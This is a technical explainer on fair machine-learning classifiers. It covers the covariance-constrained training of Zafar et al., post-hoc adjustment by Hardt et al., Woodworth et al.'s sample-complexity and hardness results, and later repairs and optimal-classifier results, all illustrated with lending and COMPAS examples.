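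| | Accuracy now | Accuracy after the improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 83.5% | 85% | 1.5 points |
| Equal opportunity | 82.8% | 85% | 2.2 points |
| Equalized odds | 70% | 85% | 15 points |

Without a rule, a lender might well decide that an improvement of 1.5 points is not worth the expense. Under equalized odds, the same improvement is worth ten times as much. Equal opportunity adds only a little to the incentive here, because the cheapest way to comply is to leave decisions for group 0 unchanged and lend more freely to group 1, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.53.

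The same arithmetic also shows a weakness in the argument, because a fairness rule can reduce the total reward for accuracy even as it increases the reward for accuracy about the minority. Under equalized odds, better predictions for group 0 do not benefit the lender until the predictions for group 1 catch up. Without the rule, raising group 0's accuracy by five points would increase overall accuracy by 4.5 points.

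Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, built an economic model in which this effect dominates. A firm decides how much to spend on an algorithm that, at any level of spending, separates good applicants from bad ones better in the majority than in the minority. If the law requires equal opportunity instead of a single group-blind threshold, the firm has to turn away safe applicants from the majority or accept risky ones from the minority. Greater accuracy is then less profitable, so the firm spends less on the algorithm. When bad applicants cost the firm enough, it responds to its poorer predictions by raising the approval threshold for everyone, and even the minority gets fewer approvals than under the group-blind rule.

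Elzayn and Fish (2019), in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, reached a more favorable result with a model of a monopolist that buys data separately for each group. Without regulation, the monopolist buys too little data about groups that are small or expensive to study. Limiting the ratio between the groups' error rates lowers the minority's error rate but can raise the majority's. A fixed ceiling on every group's error rate helps the minority without hurting the majority. These rules limit overall error, not the FPR and TPR separately. The model also assumes that customers benefit from accurate predictions, which Elzayn and Fish note is not true of loans, where an applicant who would default gains from being misjudged.

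Much of the disagreement depends on whether a firm can spend money on one group's predictions separately. It can in Elzayn and Fish's model, while in Fu and colleagues' model a single investment serves both groups. The incentive argument is plausible for a lender that could buy data it lacks about a minority, but much weaker for one whose accuracy depends on a shared system. Both models are theoretical and don't show how actual firms respond.

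Hardt and colleagues present their adjustment as a fallback for cases where investing in better features and more data is no longer possible. They warn that the adjusted classifier may perform poorly in absolute terms and may lose a lot of accuracy, even where theory guarantees that it is close to the best fair classifier available.

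## How Zafar et al. constrain the classifier during training

Zafar and colleagues build the fairness condition into training, so the finished classifier needs no adjustment. But training a classifier under a condition on error rates is hard, so they impose a substitute condition that is easier to handle. Most of the method's weaknesses come from the difference between the two conditions. A classifier can satisfy the substitute exactly and still have very different error rates for the two groups.

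### The ideal problem

The method is for classifiers that separate positive from negative predictions with a boundary. The simplest kind multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results:

d_θ(x) = θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x stands for the features, such as income and years in the current job, and θ for the weights. One feature is the constant 1, whose weight shifts the whole boundary. The classifier predicts 1 if d_θ(x) is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss L(θ), the sum of penalties for bad predictions about past cases.

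Ideally, the training would minimize the loss among all classifiers whose error rates differ by no more than a small amount ε. For the FPR, the problem is to

minimize L(θ)

subject to −ε ≤ D_FPR ≤ ε

where D_FPR is the FPR gap. With ε = 0.02, for example, the FPRs could differ by at most two percentage points. The FNR and the overall misclassification rate have constraints of the same form.

The usual losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a computer can start anywhere and reach the lowest point by going downhill. A constraint preserves this guarantee if the settings it permits form a convex set, meaning that every setting on the straight line between two permitted settings is also permitted. Constraints on error rates generally don't meet this condition. Suppose a lender's past borrowers include two blue defaulters, with scores of 1 and 4, and two green defaulters, with scores of 2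 and 3. At a threshold of 1, the lender accepts all four, and both FPRs are 100 percent. At a threshold of 3, both are 50 percent. But at a threshold of 2, the blue FPR is 50 percent and the green FPR is 100 percent. A constraint requiring equal FPRs would therefore permit thresholds of 1 and 3 but forbid 2, which lies between them.

In their 2019 journal version, Zafar and colleagues note another difficulty, that an error rate changes only when the boundary moves past a person in the training data. Otherwise the rate stays the same, so when training adjusts the weights in small steps, the rate gives no indication of which direction would narrow the gap.

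### From error rates to a covariance

In a companion paper on demographic parity, Zafar and colleagues had already avoided both difficulties by measuring people's distances from the boundary instead of counting predictions. The value d_θ(x) acts as a signed distance. It is positive on the side where the classifier predicts 1, negative on the other side, and larger the farther away the person is. (Strictly, it is the distance multiplied by the length of the weight vector θ.)

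To adapt the idea to errors, they multiply the distance by the true label y, which is 1 or −1. The product y·d_θ(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Taking the smaller of this product and zero gives a function g that is zero for everyone the classifier gets right, and minus the distance for everyone it gets wrong. It has three versions:

- all errors: g = min(0, y·d_θ(x))
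- false positives: g = min(0, ((1 − y)/2)·y·d_θ(x))
- false negatives: g = min(0, ((1 + y)/2)·y·d_θ(x))

The fraction (1 − y)/2 is 1 for people whose true label is −1 and 0 for everyone else, so it leaves only false positives. The fraction (1 + y)/2 does the reverse. Here are four people as examples:

| True label | Signed distance | Prediction | g, all errors | g, false positives | g, false negatives |
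|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike an error count, g changes gradually as the boundary approaches a misclassified person, so small steps can make progress.

The substitute for equal error rates is that g should have little or no covariance with the sensitive attribute z. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. On a training set of N people it is approximately

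Cov(z, g) ≈ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)·g_θ(y, x)

where z̄ is the average of z, which is the share of people in group 1. With N₀ people in group 0 and N₁ in group 1, z̄ equals N₁/N. The factor (z − z̄) is therefore −N₁/N for everyone in group 0 and N₀/N for everyone in group 1, and the sum splits into two:

Cov(z, g) ≈ (1/N) [−(N₁/N) Σ_{group 0} g + (N₀/N) Σ_{group 1} g]

A little algebra makes this easier to interpret:

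Cov(z, g) ≈ (N₀N₁/N²) × (average g in group 1 − average g in group 0)

The covariance is zero exactly when the average of g is the same in both groups. Since g is zero for correct predictions, this average depends on how often the classifier makes errors in a group and how far the misclassified points are from the boundary.

For the lender with 30 applicants and a threshold of 3, we can place the boundary halfway between scores 2 and 3, so an applicant's signed distance is the score minus 2.5. The lender rejects two blue applicants who would repay, at 0.5 and 1.5 below the boundary, and three green ones, at 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 below it. The false-negative version of g sums to −2 for the blue group and −2.5 for the green group. Each group has 15 members, so the averages are −0.13 and −0.17.

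Training then constrains the covariance to lie between −c and c. The limit c serves the same purpose as ε, but it is in units of distance, so a value like 0.1 does not show how large an FPR gap it allows. Zafar et al. therefore set c relative to the covariance of the unconstrained classifier. If that covariance has magnitude c*, they use c = m·c*, with m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the constraint changes nothing, and at m = 0 it requires zero covariance.

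Halving m does not necessarily halve the gap in error rates. If a developer halves every weight in θ, the covariance halves, but no decision changes. Training discourages this because it increases the loss of a well-fitted model, but some of the reduction in covariance can still come from smaller weights instead of fairer decisions.

### The logistic regression version

Logistic regression turns the signed distance into a probability, p(y = 1 | x, θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)), and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. With the fairness constraint, the full problem is to

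minimize −Σ log p(y | x, θ)

subject to −c ≤ −(N₁/N) Σ_{group 0} g_θ(y, x) + (N₀/N) Σ_{group 1} g_θ(y, x) ≤ c

Here c absorbs the factor 1/N. A developer uses the false-positive version of g to equalize FPRs and the false-negative version to equalize FNRs. Equalized odds requires both constraints at once. The same constraints also work for support vector machines, another boundary-based classifier.

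The training problem uses the sensitive attribute z only to sort the training cases into two groups. If the developer also leaves z out of the features x, training produces weights only for other features, such as income and years in the job. To decide on a new applicant, the lender multiplies each of the applicant's features by its weight and checks whether the total is at least zero. This calculation does not use the applicant's color, so the classifier is group-blind and meets the formal condition for avoiding disparate treatment. Training can still shift weight toward features correlated with group membership, and whether such a classifier avoids disparate treatment in substance is disputed.

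However, this method requires more at the start than Hardt and colleagues' method, which needs only totals. It requires the features, true outcome and group of every person in the training data, as well as control of the training. To use it, Broward County would have had to train its own model instead of adjusting the COMPAS labels.

Using one boundary for everyone also restricts the classifier. The lender who accepts blue applicants at 3 and green applicants at 2 cannot reproduce that policy with a group-blind rule based on the score alone. Training has to find some other combination of features that makes the groups' error rates similar, and there may not be a good one.

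### Convex-concave training

The covariance constraint is easier to handle than the original, but it is still not convex. For a linear boundary, y·d_θ(x) is a linear function of the weights. The function g is the smaller of zero and a linear function, so it is concave. In the constraint, the sum for group 0 has a negative factor, which makes it convex, while the sum for group 1 has a positive factor and stays concave. The constraint is therefore the difference of two convex functions. The 2017 paper and the journal version both mistakenly call g convex, but the error is harmless because a convex g would only swap the roles of the two groups and the constraint would keep this form.

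*Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016) presents a method suited to such constraints, along with a Python package. The method starts from some set of weights and replaces the concave part of each constraint with a linear approximation at that point. The approximate problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. The method then makes a new approximation at the solution and repeats until the weights settle.

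In the constraint that keeps the covariance below c, the straight-line approximation of g fixes the list of misclassified people in group 1 for one round. During that round, each person on the list contributes their value of y·d_θ(x), even if the new weights would classify them correctly, and everyone else in the group contributes zero, even if the new weights would misclassify them. The approximation does the same for group 0 in the constraint that keeps the covariance above −c. The next round starts with updated lists.

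A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so any weights that satisfy the approximate constraint also satisfy the covariance constraint. In practice, solvers often permit violations in early rounds and penalize them more and more heavily. fairensics, a library that wraps Zafar et al.'s released code, starts from the unconstrained classifier by default, raises the penalty by 20 percent per round and allows up to 50 rounds. It warns the user if the constraint is still violated at the end.

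Convex-concave programming is not guaranteed to find the best classifier, and Shen and colleagues call it an "organized heuristic". *DC Semidefinite Programming and Cone Constrained DC Optimization* (2021) proves that the basic procedure converges to a critical point, which roughly means that tiny changes to the weights no longer help. A very different set of weights may still have a lower loss, and another starting point may lead to another classifier. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) mentions branch and bound, a method that finds the global optimum by dividing the possible settings into regions and ruling out those that cannot contain it, but finding a local solution takes less computing.

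Zafar and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee a global optimum, though they say such heuristics work well in practice. In the journal version, they add that another classifier may have both a lower loss and a lower covariance than the one training finds. Their method for demographic parity doesn't have this problem, because its covariance uses d_θ(x) directly and is linear in the weights. A developer can also reverse that method by limiting the loss and minimizing the unfairness. Reversing the error-rate method would put the difference of convex functions into the objective, which they report standard convex-concave solvers did not support.

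Their method leaves out the false discovery and false omission rates because the sets of people these rates are measured on change during training. The FPR is measured on people whose true label is negative, and training doesn't change who they are. The false discovery rate is measured on people with positive predictions, so its numerator and denominator both depend on the classifier's weights. According to the journal version, a covariance for these rates is easy to define but hard to turn into a convex-concave constraint. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) identifies the same obstacle in another training framework and addresses such ratios by solving problems with simpler, linear constraints as a subroutine.

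### Zero covariance with unequal error rates

Even with a perfect solver, zero covariance does not guarantee equal error rates. For example, two groups of equal size might each have ten members whose true label is negative. In group 0, the classifier makes one false positive, at a distance of 4 from the boundary. In group 1, it makes four, each at a distance of 1. The sum of g is −4 in both groups, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies even the strictest version of the constraint, although its FPR is 10 percent in group 0 and 40 percent in group 1.

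Zafar et al. acknowledge in a footnote to the journal version that zero covariance doesn't imply fairness, which is why they call the measure a proxy. Equal error rates don't always make the covariance approximately zero either, although Zafar et al. claim in both versions that they do. If the groups had equal FPRs, with one false positive each, at a distance of 4 from the boundary in group 0 and 1 in group 1, the covariance would not be zero. The constraint can therefore reject a fair classifier as well as accept an unfair one. It works best when the errors in both groups are about equally far from the boundary.

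The 2017 formula has another flaw, unrelated to distance. It averages g over all members of a group, while the FPR is calculated only over members whose true label is negative. Suppose each group has 100 people and ten false positives, all at a distance of 1, but the true label is negative for 50 people in group 0 and 80 in group 1. The average of g is −0.1 in both groups, so the covariance is zero, even though the FPR is 20 percent in group 0 and 12.5 percent in group 1.

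The journal version corrects this by calculating the FPR covariance only over people whose true label is negative. It states that the 2017 formula "would not fully remove disparate mistreatment" when base rates differ. In the example, the averages become −0.2 and −0.125, and the covariance is no longer zero. The lender's FNRs differ by 40 points, but the old formula gave similar averages for false negatives, −0.13 and −0.17. Dividing the sums by the number of people who would repay changes these to −0.2 and −0.5.

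This difference matters for the COMPAS recidivism data that Zafar and colleagues used, in which 48 percent of Black and 61 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. If all false positives were equally far from the boundary, zero covariance under the 2017 formula would leave the false positive rate about 28 percent higher for Black defendants (for example, 25.5 percent versus 20 percent). The released code, as fairensics reproduces it, includes only people whose true label is negative in the false positive rate constraint, so developers get the corrected formula if they use that code but not if they follow the 2017 paper.

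The correction doesn't account for distances from the decision boundary, which also make the constraint unreliable in small samples. Zafar and colleagues warn that the covariance may be inaccurate when the training set is small. Only errors contribute to it, so the effective sample is smaller than the training set. A group with 100 actual negatives and a false positive rate of 10 percent has ten false positives, and one of them far from the boundary can dominate the average.

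### Later criticism and repairs

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined several such substitutes, mainly for demographic parity. Their strongest criticism is of the linear covariance from the companion paper. Shifting the boundary without turning it adds the same constant to everybody's signed distance. The factors (z − z̄) add up to zero, so the constant cancels and the covariance stays the same, although the shift may greatly change how many people from each group the classifier accepts. The version with min(0, ·) does not have this flaw. On a small artificial data set, they found that it followed the true gap more closely than the linear version, but was still far off for most classifiers.

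They also found that a flexible model can satisfy the linear substitute constraint by changing its scores for a few people, which affects the covariance a lot but the true gap very little. On census data, tightening the constraint had no effect on the true gap unless the developer also forced the model to be simple. Their tests on real data covered only the linear version, so the results are indirect evidence about the method for error rates. But g is also unbounded for misclassified people, and nothing in its definition prevents the same problem.

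In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how many people fall unusually far from the boundary. With the linear covariance, they made up 7.6 percent of cases in the same census data, 5.1 percent in the COMPAS data and 0.8 percent in a bank's marketing data. Nearly all of them had positive predictions. Every such person distorts the linear covariance, but only those who are misclassified distort the version for error rates.

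Zafar et al. limit how much any one person can count by replacing the distance d with 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1 and becomes more like a yes-or-no count as w grows. With w = 4, a false positive at a distance of 1 counts as 0.98 and one at a distance of 4 as almost exactly 1, so four false positives at a distance of 1 count about four times as much as one at a distance of 4. However, people just on the negative side of the boundary also add to the total, and a large w brings back the flat stretches that make training difficult.

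In their experiments, replacing the linear covariance with the S-shaped function reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 6.0 to 2.9 percentage points on the census data, from 3.7 to 1.4 on the bank data and from 3.9 to 3.0 on COMPAS. Accuracy fell by less than one point on each dataset. Only the improvement on the census data is large relative to the variation between runs. The linear method is no longer convex with the S-shaped function, but the method for error rates is already non-convex.

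*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) instead restores convexity by using two substitutes for the same gap, a convex one in the constraint that keeps the gap from being too high and a concave one in the constraint that keeps it from being too low. It includes formulas for setting the constraints' limits so that the true gap stays within a chosen range. Lohaus and colleagues showed that the two constraints can be impossible to satisfy together. On their artificial data, no classifier satisfied both unless the permitted gap was more than 1.13. Since a gap between two acceptance rates can never exceed 1, the guarantee placed no real limit on the gap in that case.

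Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, adds to the loss a convex substitute for the gap, multiplied by a weight λ. When λ is zero, the classifier favors one group, and when λ is large enough, it usually favors the other. They proved that, under fairly mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so if the favored group switches, the gap is zero at some λ in between. SearchFair finds this λ by repeatedly halving the interval and measuring the true gap each time, and ten rounds were enough in their experiments. Like the method of Zafar and colleagues, it leaves the sensitive attribute out of the features.

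The guarantee covers fairness, up to sampling error, but not accuracy. When Lohaus and colleagues required demographic parity on the census data, SearchFair produced a classifier that gave almost everyone the same prediction. They designed the search for a single condition, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity. Equalized odds requires two gaps to be zero at once, which a search over one λ cannot ensure.

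## What has been proved about each method

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a trained model can produce the best possible fair classifier, provided the model outputs the right probabilities. Zafar and colleagues did not prove a comparable result for their covariance constraint. Later work showed that Hardt and colleagues' condition on the probabilities matters a great deal, and that training a fair classifier directly is computationally hard.

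### The best fair classifier

The proof starts from the Bayes-optimal score, which is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the model may see, including the group:

r*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Hardt and colleagues proved that a derived predictor, which uses only the Bayes optimal score, the group and perhaps a coin toss, can achieve the lowest expected loss of any classifier satisfying equalized odds, including those that use all the features. The same is true for equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other condition that depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, groups and true outcomes.

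The proof relies on a derived predictor's ability to copy any other classifier. Suppose a lender has a fair classifier that uses every feature, and a blue applicant has a true probability of repaying of 0.7. The lender picks a random blue applicant with the same probability and runs the classifier on that person's features instead of the original applicant's. If the classifier approves 40 percent of blue applicants at 0.7, the copy approves each of them with a probability of 40 percent. The lender needs to know only the original applicant's probability of repaying and group.

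The copy approves different people but has the same FPR, TPR and expected cost as the classifier. Among blue applicants with a score of 0.7, 70 percent repay whatever their other features are, so lending to a random 40 percent of them produces the same mix of good and bad loans, on average, as lending to the 40 percent the classifier picked. The same is true at every score in both groups. The best fair classifier also has a copy, which is a derived predictor.

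The argument fails when the score leaves out relevant information, because a classifier that uses that information can do better than a random draw among people with the same score.

### Scores that are nearly right

No lender knows the true probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound on the damage from using an estimated score R̂. If a mistake costs at most 1, some fair classifier derived from R̂ and the group satisfies

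expected cost ≤ cost of the best fair classifier + 2√2 · d(R̂, r*)

where d is the conditional Kolmogorov distance. To calculate it, divide people into four sets by group and true outcome. For each set and each threshold, compare the share of people above the threshold under the two scores. The distance is the largest difference found anywhere. These shares are FPRs and TPRs, so a distance of 0.05 means that switching from one score to the other, at the same threshold, never changes either group's FPR or TPR by more than five points.

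The constant 2√2 comes from the geometry of the ROC plot. If the distance is d, each group has a point on its new curve within √2·d of the best fair point. The two groups' points may differ, but both groups can always reach a common point within 2d of the best fair point. Moving there changes the expected loss by at most √2 times the length of the move, so by at most 2√2·d, or about 2.8d.

A distance of 0.01 therefore adds less than three percentage points to the error rate, while a distance of 0.05 could add 14. Tossing a fair coin for everyone also satisfies equalized odds, with an error rate of 50 percent. If the best fair classifier has an error rate of 20 percent, the bound is no better than the coin toss's 50 percent once the distance passes about 0.11.

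The distance can be small even if the score is wrong about individuals, as long as the overall shares agree. It is also too strict, because halving every true probability can make it very large even though the ROC curves don't change and the adjustment works as well as before. Developers can't calculate the distance, since they don't know r*. The theorem is a reason to estimate probabilities well, but developers can't use it to work out how close a particular classifier is to the best one.

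### When correction leaves only a coin toss

The adjustment in Hardt et al. (2016) can produce a useless classifier even when a nearly perfect fair one exists. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth et al., 2017), which Srebro co-wrote, as he did the 2016 paper, constructs such a case.

Half of all people in the example are truly positive. There are two pieces of information, the group A and one feature X, both 0 or 1. The group matches the true label with a probability of 1 − ε, the feature matches it with a probability of 1 − 2ε, and their errors are unrelated. With ε = 0.05, the group is right 95 percent of the time and the feature 90 percent. For 2,000 people, the expected counts are these:

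| Group | Feature X | Truly positive | Truly negative | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 95 | 32.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

The most accurate yes-or-no classifier predicts positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two, so its prediction always equals the group number, whatever the value of X. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 5 percent, but it is as unfair as possible, because its FPR and TPR are both 100 percent in group 1 and 0 percent in group 0.

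The adjustment uses only this label and the group. Because the two are now identical, it can only choose a probability of a positive decision for each group, and equalized odds forces the two probabilities to be equal. Everyone then has the same chance of a positive decision, and the decisions are wrong 50 percent of the time. Predicting from X alone would have satisfied equalized odds, with an FPR of 10 percent and a TPR of 90 percent in both groups, and would have been wrong only 10 percent of the time.

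This does not contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which is about probabilities, not labels. If the model outputs the probabilities in the last column, the lender can set a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. The adjusted classifier then outputs yes exactly when X is 1, and its error rate is 10 percent, the same as that of the best fair classifier. When both are available, it is therefore better to adjust a probability score than a yes-or-no label.

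The result also depends on the training loss. Squared loss and logistic loss are lowest on average when a model predicts the true probabilities, but this isn't true of hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the best unrestricted model under hinge loss also copies the group in this example, and that correcting it again produces the same prediction for everyone.

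Their second example shows that even squared loss isn't enough when the model has a restricted form. Suppose a developer keeps a linear model simple by allowing it only one of the two inputs. Training selects the group, because it is the better predictor, and the model outputs 0.95 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 0. These probabilities are correct given only the group, but the model doesn't use X, so the corrected predictor is again a constant, with a squared loss of 0.25. A model that used X instead would have been fair, with a squared loss of 0.09. Limiting the total size of the weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, can have the same effect.

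Every model trained on finite data has some restriction of this kind, so "use probabilities" is only a partial answer. Still, both examples require a model whose inputs include the group or something very close to it. If the developer leaves A out of the inputs, the most accurate classifier uses X and is fair without any correction. Leaving A out may not help with real data, since other features can reveal the group almost as well. Experiments are needed to show how often cases like these occur in practice.

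### What a finite sample can establish

Hardt and colleagues treat the error rates as known. Woodworth and colleagues studied the case where a developer must estimate them. Their first conclusion is that a developer cannot certify exact equality with any amount of data, because a classifier with equal rates in a sample will almost certainly have slightly different rates in the population.

Exact equality is often impossible even within the sample. If one group has two truly positive people and the other has three, the first group's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A deterministic classifier can equalize the two rates only by accepting all five or none of them.

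They therefore call a classifier α-discriminatory if neither the FPR gap nor the TPR gap is larger than α. Because each gap compares rates within a group, a small minority counts as much as the majority. To check a classifier, they measure the larger of its two gaps in a sample of n people and raise an alarm if it exceeds α/2. They proved that the verdict is right with a probability of at least 1 − δ, both for classifiers with no gap and for classifiers with a gap of α or more, if

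n > 16 · log(32/δ) / (α² · P_min)

where P_min is the share of people in the smallest of the four sets formed by group and outcome. For classifiers with a gap somewhere between 0 and α, the verdict can go either way.

In ProPublica's file, the smallest set is white reoffenders, at 16 percent. This formula would require about 16,500 people to tell a 20-point gap from no gap with 95 percent confidence, and the file has 6,150. But the formula is very cautious because it has to cover every possible case. An ordinary margin-of-error calculation puts the FPR gap in the file at 21 points, give or take 3, so the gap clearly exists.

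Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as much data. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, the sample must be ten times as large as for one that makes up 10 percent, because the test requires the same number of people from the group in either case.

### Training and correcting in two steps

A natural way to train a fair classifier is to choose the one with the fewest mistakes among those with a small gap in the training data. Woodworth and colleagues proved that when there are many classifiers to choose from, the chosen one can have a large gap in the population. Some classifiers have a small gap in the training data only by chance, and this method may well choose one of them. In the worst case, the gap in the population grows with the complexity of the class of classifiers.

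Their solution combines the two approaches:

1. Split the data in half. On the first half, find the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those whose FPR and TPR gaps are below a small limit.
2. On the second half, adjust that classifier's labels with the coin tosses of Hardt and colleagues, choosing the four probabilities that give the fewest mistakes while keeping both gaps below another small limit.

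The second step has only four numbers to set, and it sets them on data that played no part in the training, so there is little room for luck. With high probability, the final gap is at most a constant times

√(log(1/δ) / (n · P_min))

and this expression doesn't contain the complexity of the model. The amount of data needed to guarantee a gap of at most α is, up to a constant, the same as the amount needed to detect a gap of α in a finished classifier. No method could do fundamentally better.

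Complexity still affects accuracy. The final classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier in the class by at most a constant times

√((VC + log(1/δ)) / (n · P_min))

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of cases that classifiers in the class can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. For linear boundaries it is one more than the number of features, so a lender who adds features needs more data to stay close to the best fair classifier, but not to keep the gap small.

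The first step is necessary because it limits the error that the second one adds. Woodworth and colleagues proved that removing a gap of α completely, with the best possible coin tosses, adds at most α to the error rate. In the earlier example, with FPRs of 0.10 and 0.30 and TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70, the larger gap was 20 points and the correction added 7.5 points of error. The classifier that copies the group has a gap of 100 points, so the bound allows the correction to ruin it. If training has already reduced the gap to two points, the correction adds at most two points of error.

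A developer can also repeat the second step whenever new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model. But the decision maker must know each person's group, which Zafar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Why training is hard

The two-step procedure uses data about as well as any method can, but nobody can carry out its first step efficiently for most interesting classes of models. Even without a fairness condition, finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is intractable in general. The usual workaround is to minimize a convex loss over linear boundaries, as Zafar and colleagues do. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, the problem remains intractable even then if the classifier must also have nearly equal error rates across groups.

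The task in their theorem is to find a predictor whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of the best fair linear predictor's and whose FPR and TPR gaps are below 1/8. The predictor may be randomized and doesn't have to be linear. They state that this task takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that refuting random K-XOR formulas is computationally hard.

The proof turns a hard learning problem into a fair learning problem. Everyone in the hard problem becomes group 1. The proof then adds a group 0 with only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a fair classifier with a low overall loss must also predict well in group 1. A fast method for fair learning would therefore solve the hard problem too. If the best linear boundary in the hard problem is wrong less than 10 percent of the time, the method would produce a classifier that is wrong at most about 46 percent of the time.

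Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, proved under the K-XOR assumption that no polynomial-time method can reliably achieve accuracy noticeably above 50 percent, even when some linear boundary is almost always right. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem rules out only these methods, so the phrase "exponential time" overstates the result.

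A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on n true-or-false variables. Each constraint covers K of the variables and specifies whether the number of true ones must be odd or even. When there are many random constraints, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. Refuting a random formula means recognizing that no assignment comes close to satisfying all of it. Daniely assumes that there are constants c > 0 and η between 0 and 1/2 such that, for every K, no efficient algorithm can distinguish random formulas with n^(c·log(K)·√K) constraints from formulas in which some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − η of the constraints. If η were zero, Gaussian elimination would solve the problem.

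The K-XOR assumption is different from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time in the worst case. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that the new algorithm works for 3-SAT and its close relatives but not for hard problems in general. The algorithm also takes far more than polynomial time. The K-XOR assumption is about random instances of a different problem and rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the refutation does not overturn it.

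The assumption has not been refuted, though the evidence for it is indirect. The best known polynomial-time algorithms need roughly n^(K/2) constraints, which for large K is far more than the assumption allows. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, notes that sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful and well-studied family, cannot succeed with fewer. But Bangachev warns that such limits are a poor guide to the easier task of telling random equations from ones with a hidden solution, at least when the share of wrong equations shrinks as n grows, whereas in Daniely's assumption that share stays fixed.

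Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, beat the sum-of-squares limit for equations that involve many variables. They report that the best known algorithms do not beat it for equations with only K variables each. The public-key encryption in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) still relies on a related assumption.

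The hardness theorem is about the worst case, so fair training may not be hard on a bank's actual data. But the theorem implies that a fast method must either lack a general guarantee or aim at something easier than nearly equal error rates. Zafar and colleagues chose the easier aim. Woodworth and colleagues describe the work of Zafar and colleagues as mainly applied and observe that it offers no guarantee about learning or fairness. The covariance alone cannot guarantee fairness, since it can be zero when the error rates differ.

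### An easier condition

Woodworth and colleagues proposed a substitute of their own, equalized correlations. A score R satisfies it when

corr(R, A) = corr(R, Y) · corr(Y, A)

The score may be correlated with the group, but only as much as the product of their correlations with the true outcome. In the 2,000-person example, the correlation with the outcome is 0.8 for X and 0.9 for the group. The correlation between X and the group is 0.72, which equals the product, so X passes. A score that copies the group fails, because its correlation with the group is 1 and the product is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

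For a linear score, this condition is linear in the weights, so training with any convex loss is a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, under squared loss, the best linear score satisfying the condition is a simple function of the best unrestricted linear score and the group, so correcting the score after training is as good as training with the condition.

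Equalized correlations is generally a weaker condition than equalized odds. The two are equivalent for linear scores when the features, group and outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, but a yes-or-no outcome is never normally distributed. A classifier with equalized correlations can therefore still have unequal error rates, as can one with zero covariance.

### Recent results on optimal classifiers

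Later work has extended the optimality result of Hardt and colleagues to more criteria and to classifiers that don't see the group. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) covers group-aware classifiers. Its criteria include predictive parity, which requires equal false discovery rates, a condition Zafar and colleagues had to leave out. Earlier work had shown that applying a separate threshold for each group to the true probabilities is optimal for a broad family of such criteria. Jiang and Dobriban instead start from whatever score is available and search for the best error rates within each group's ROC hull.

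They get around the difficulty with the false discovery rate, which is a ratio, by fixing a target for it. If the target is 40 percent in every group, false positives must make up 40 percent of each group's positive predictions, and this condition is linear in the FPR and TPR. A linear program finds the best rates for that target, and an outer search tries other targets. The method can keep the gaps in approval rates, error rates and false discovery rates small at once, although it is generally impossible to make them all zero. Jiang and Dobriban found that estimates of the theoretically optimal thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, so a proof of optimality may be of little use in a small sample.

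For group-blind classifiers, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the form of the best one for any number of classes and groups. It needs to know, for each person, the probability of every combination of group and true outcome given the features. If the lender wants equal opportunity for blue and green applicants and the green TPR is too low, the result amounts to lending when

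w_green · P(green and repays | x) + w_blue · P(blue and repays | x) > P(defaults | x)

with w_green above 1 and w_blue below 1. The weights are the same for everyone, and the lender chooses them so that the TPRs become equal.

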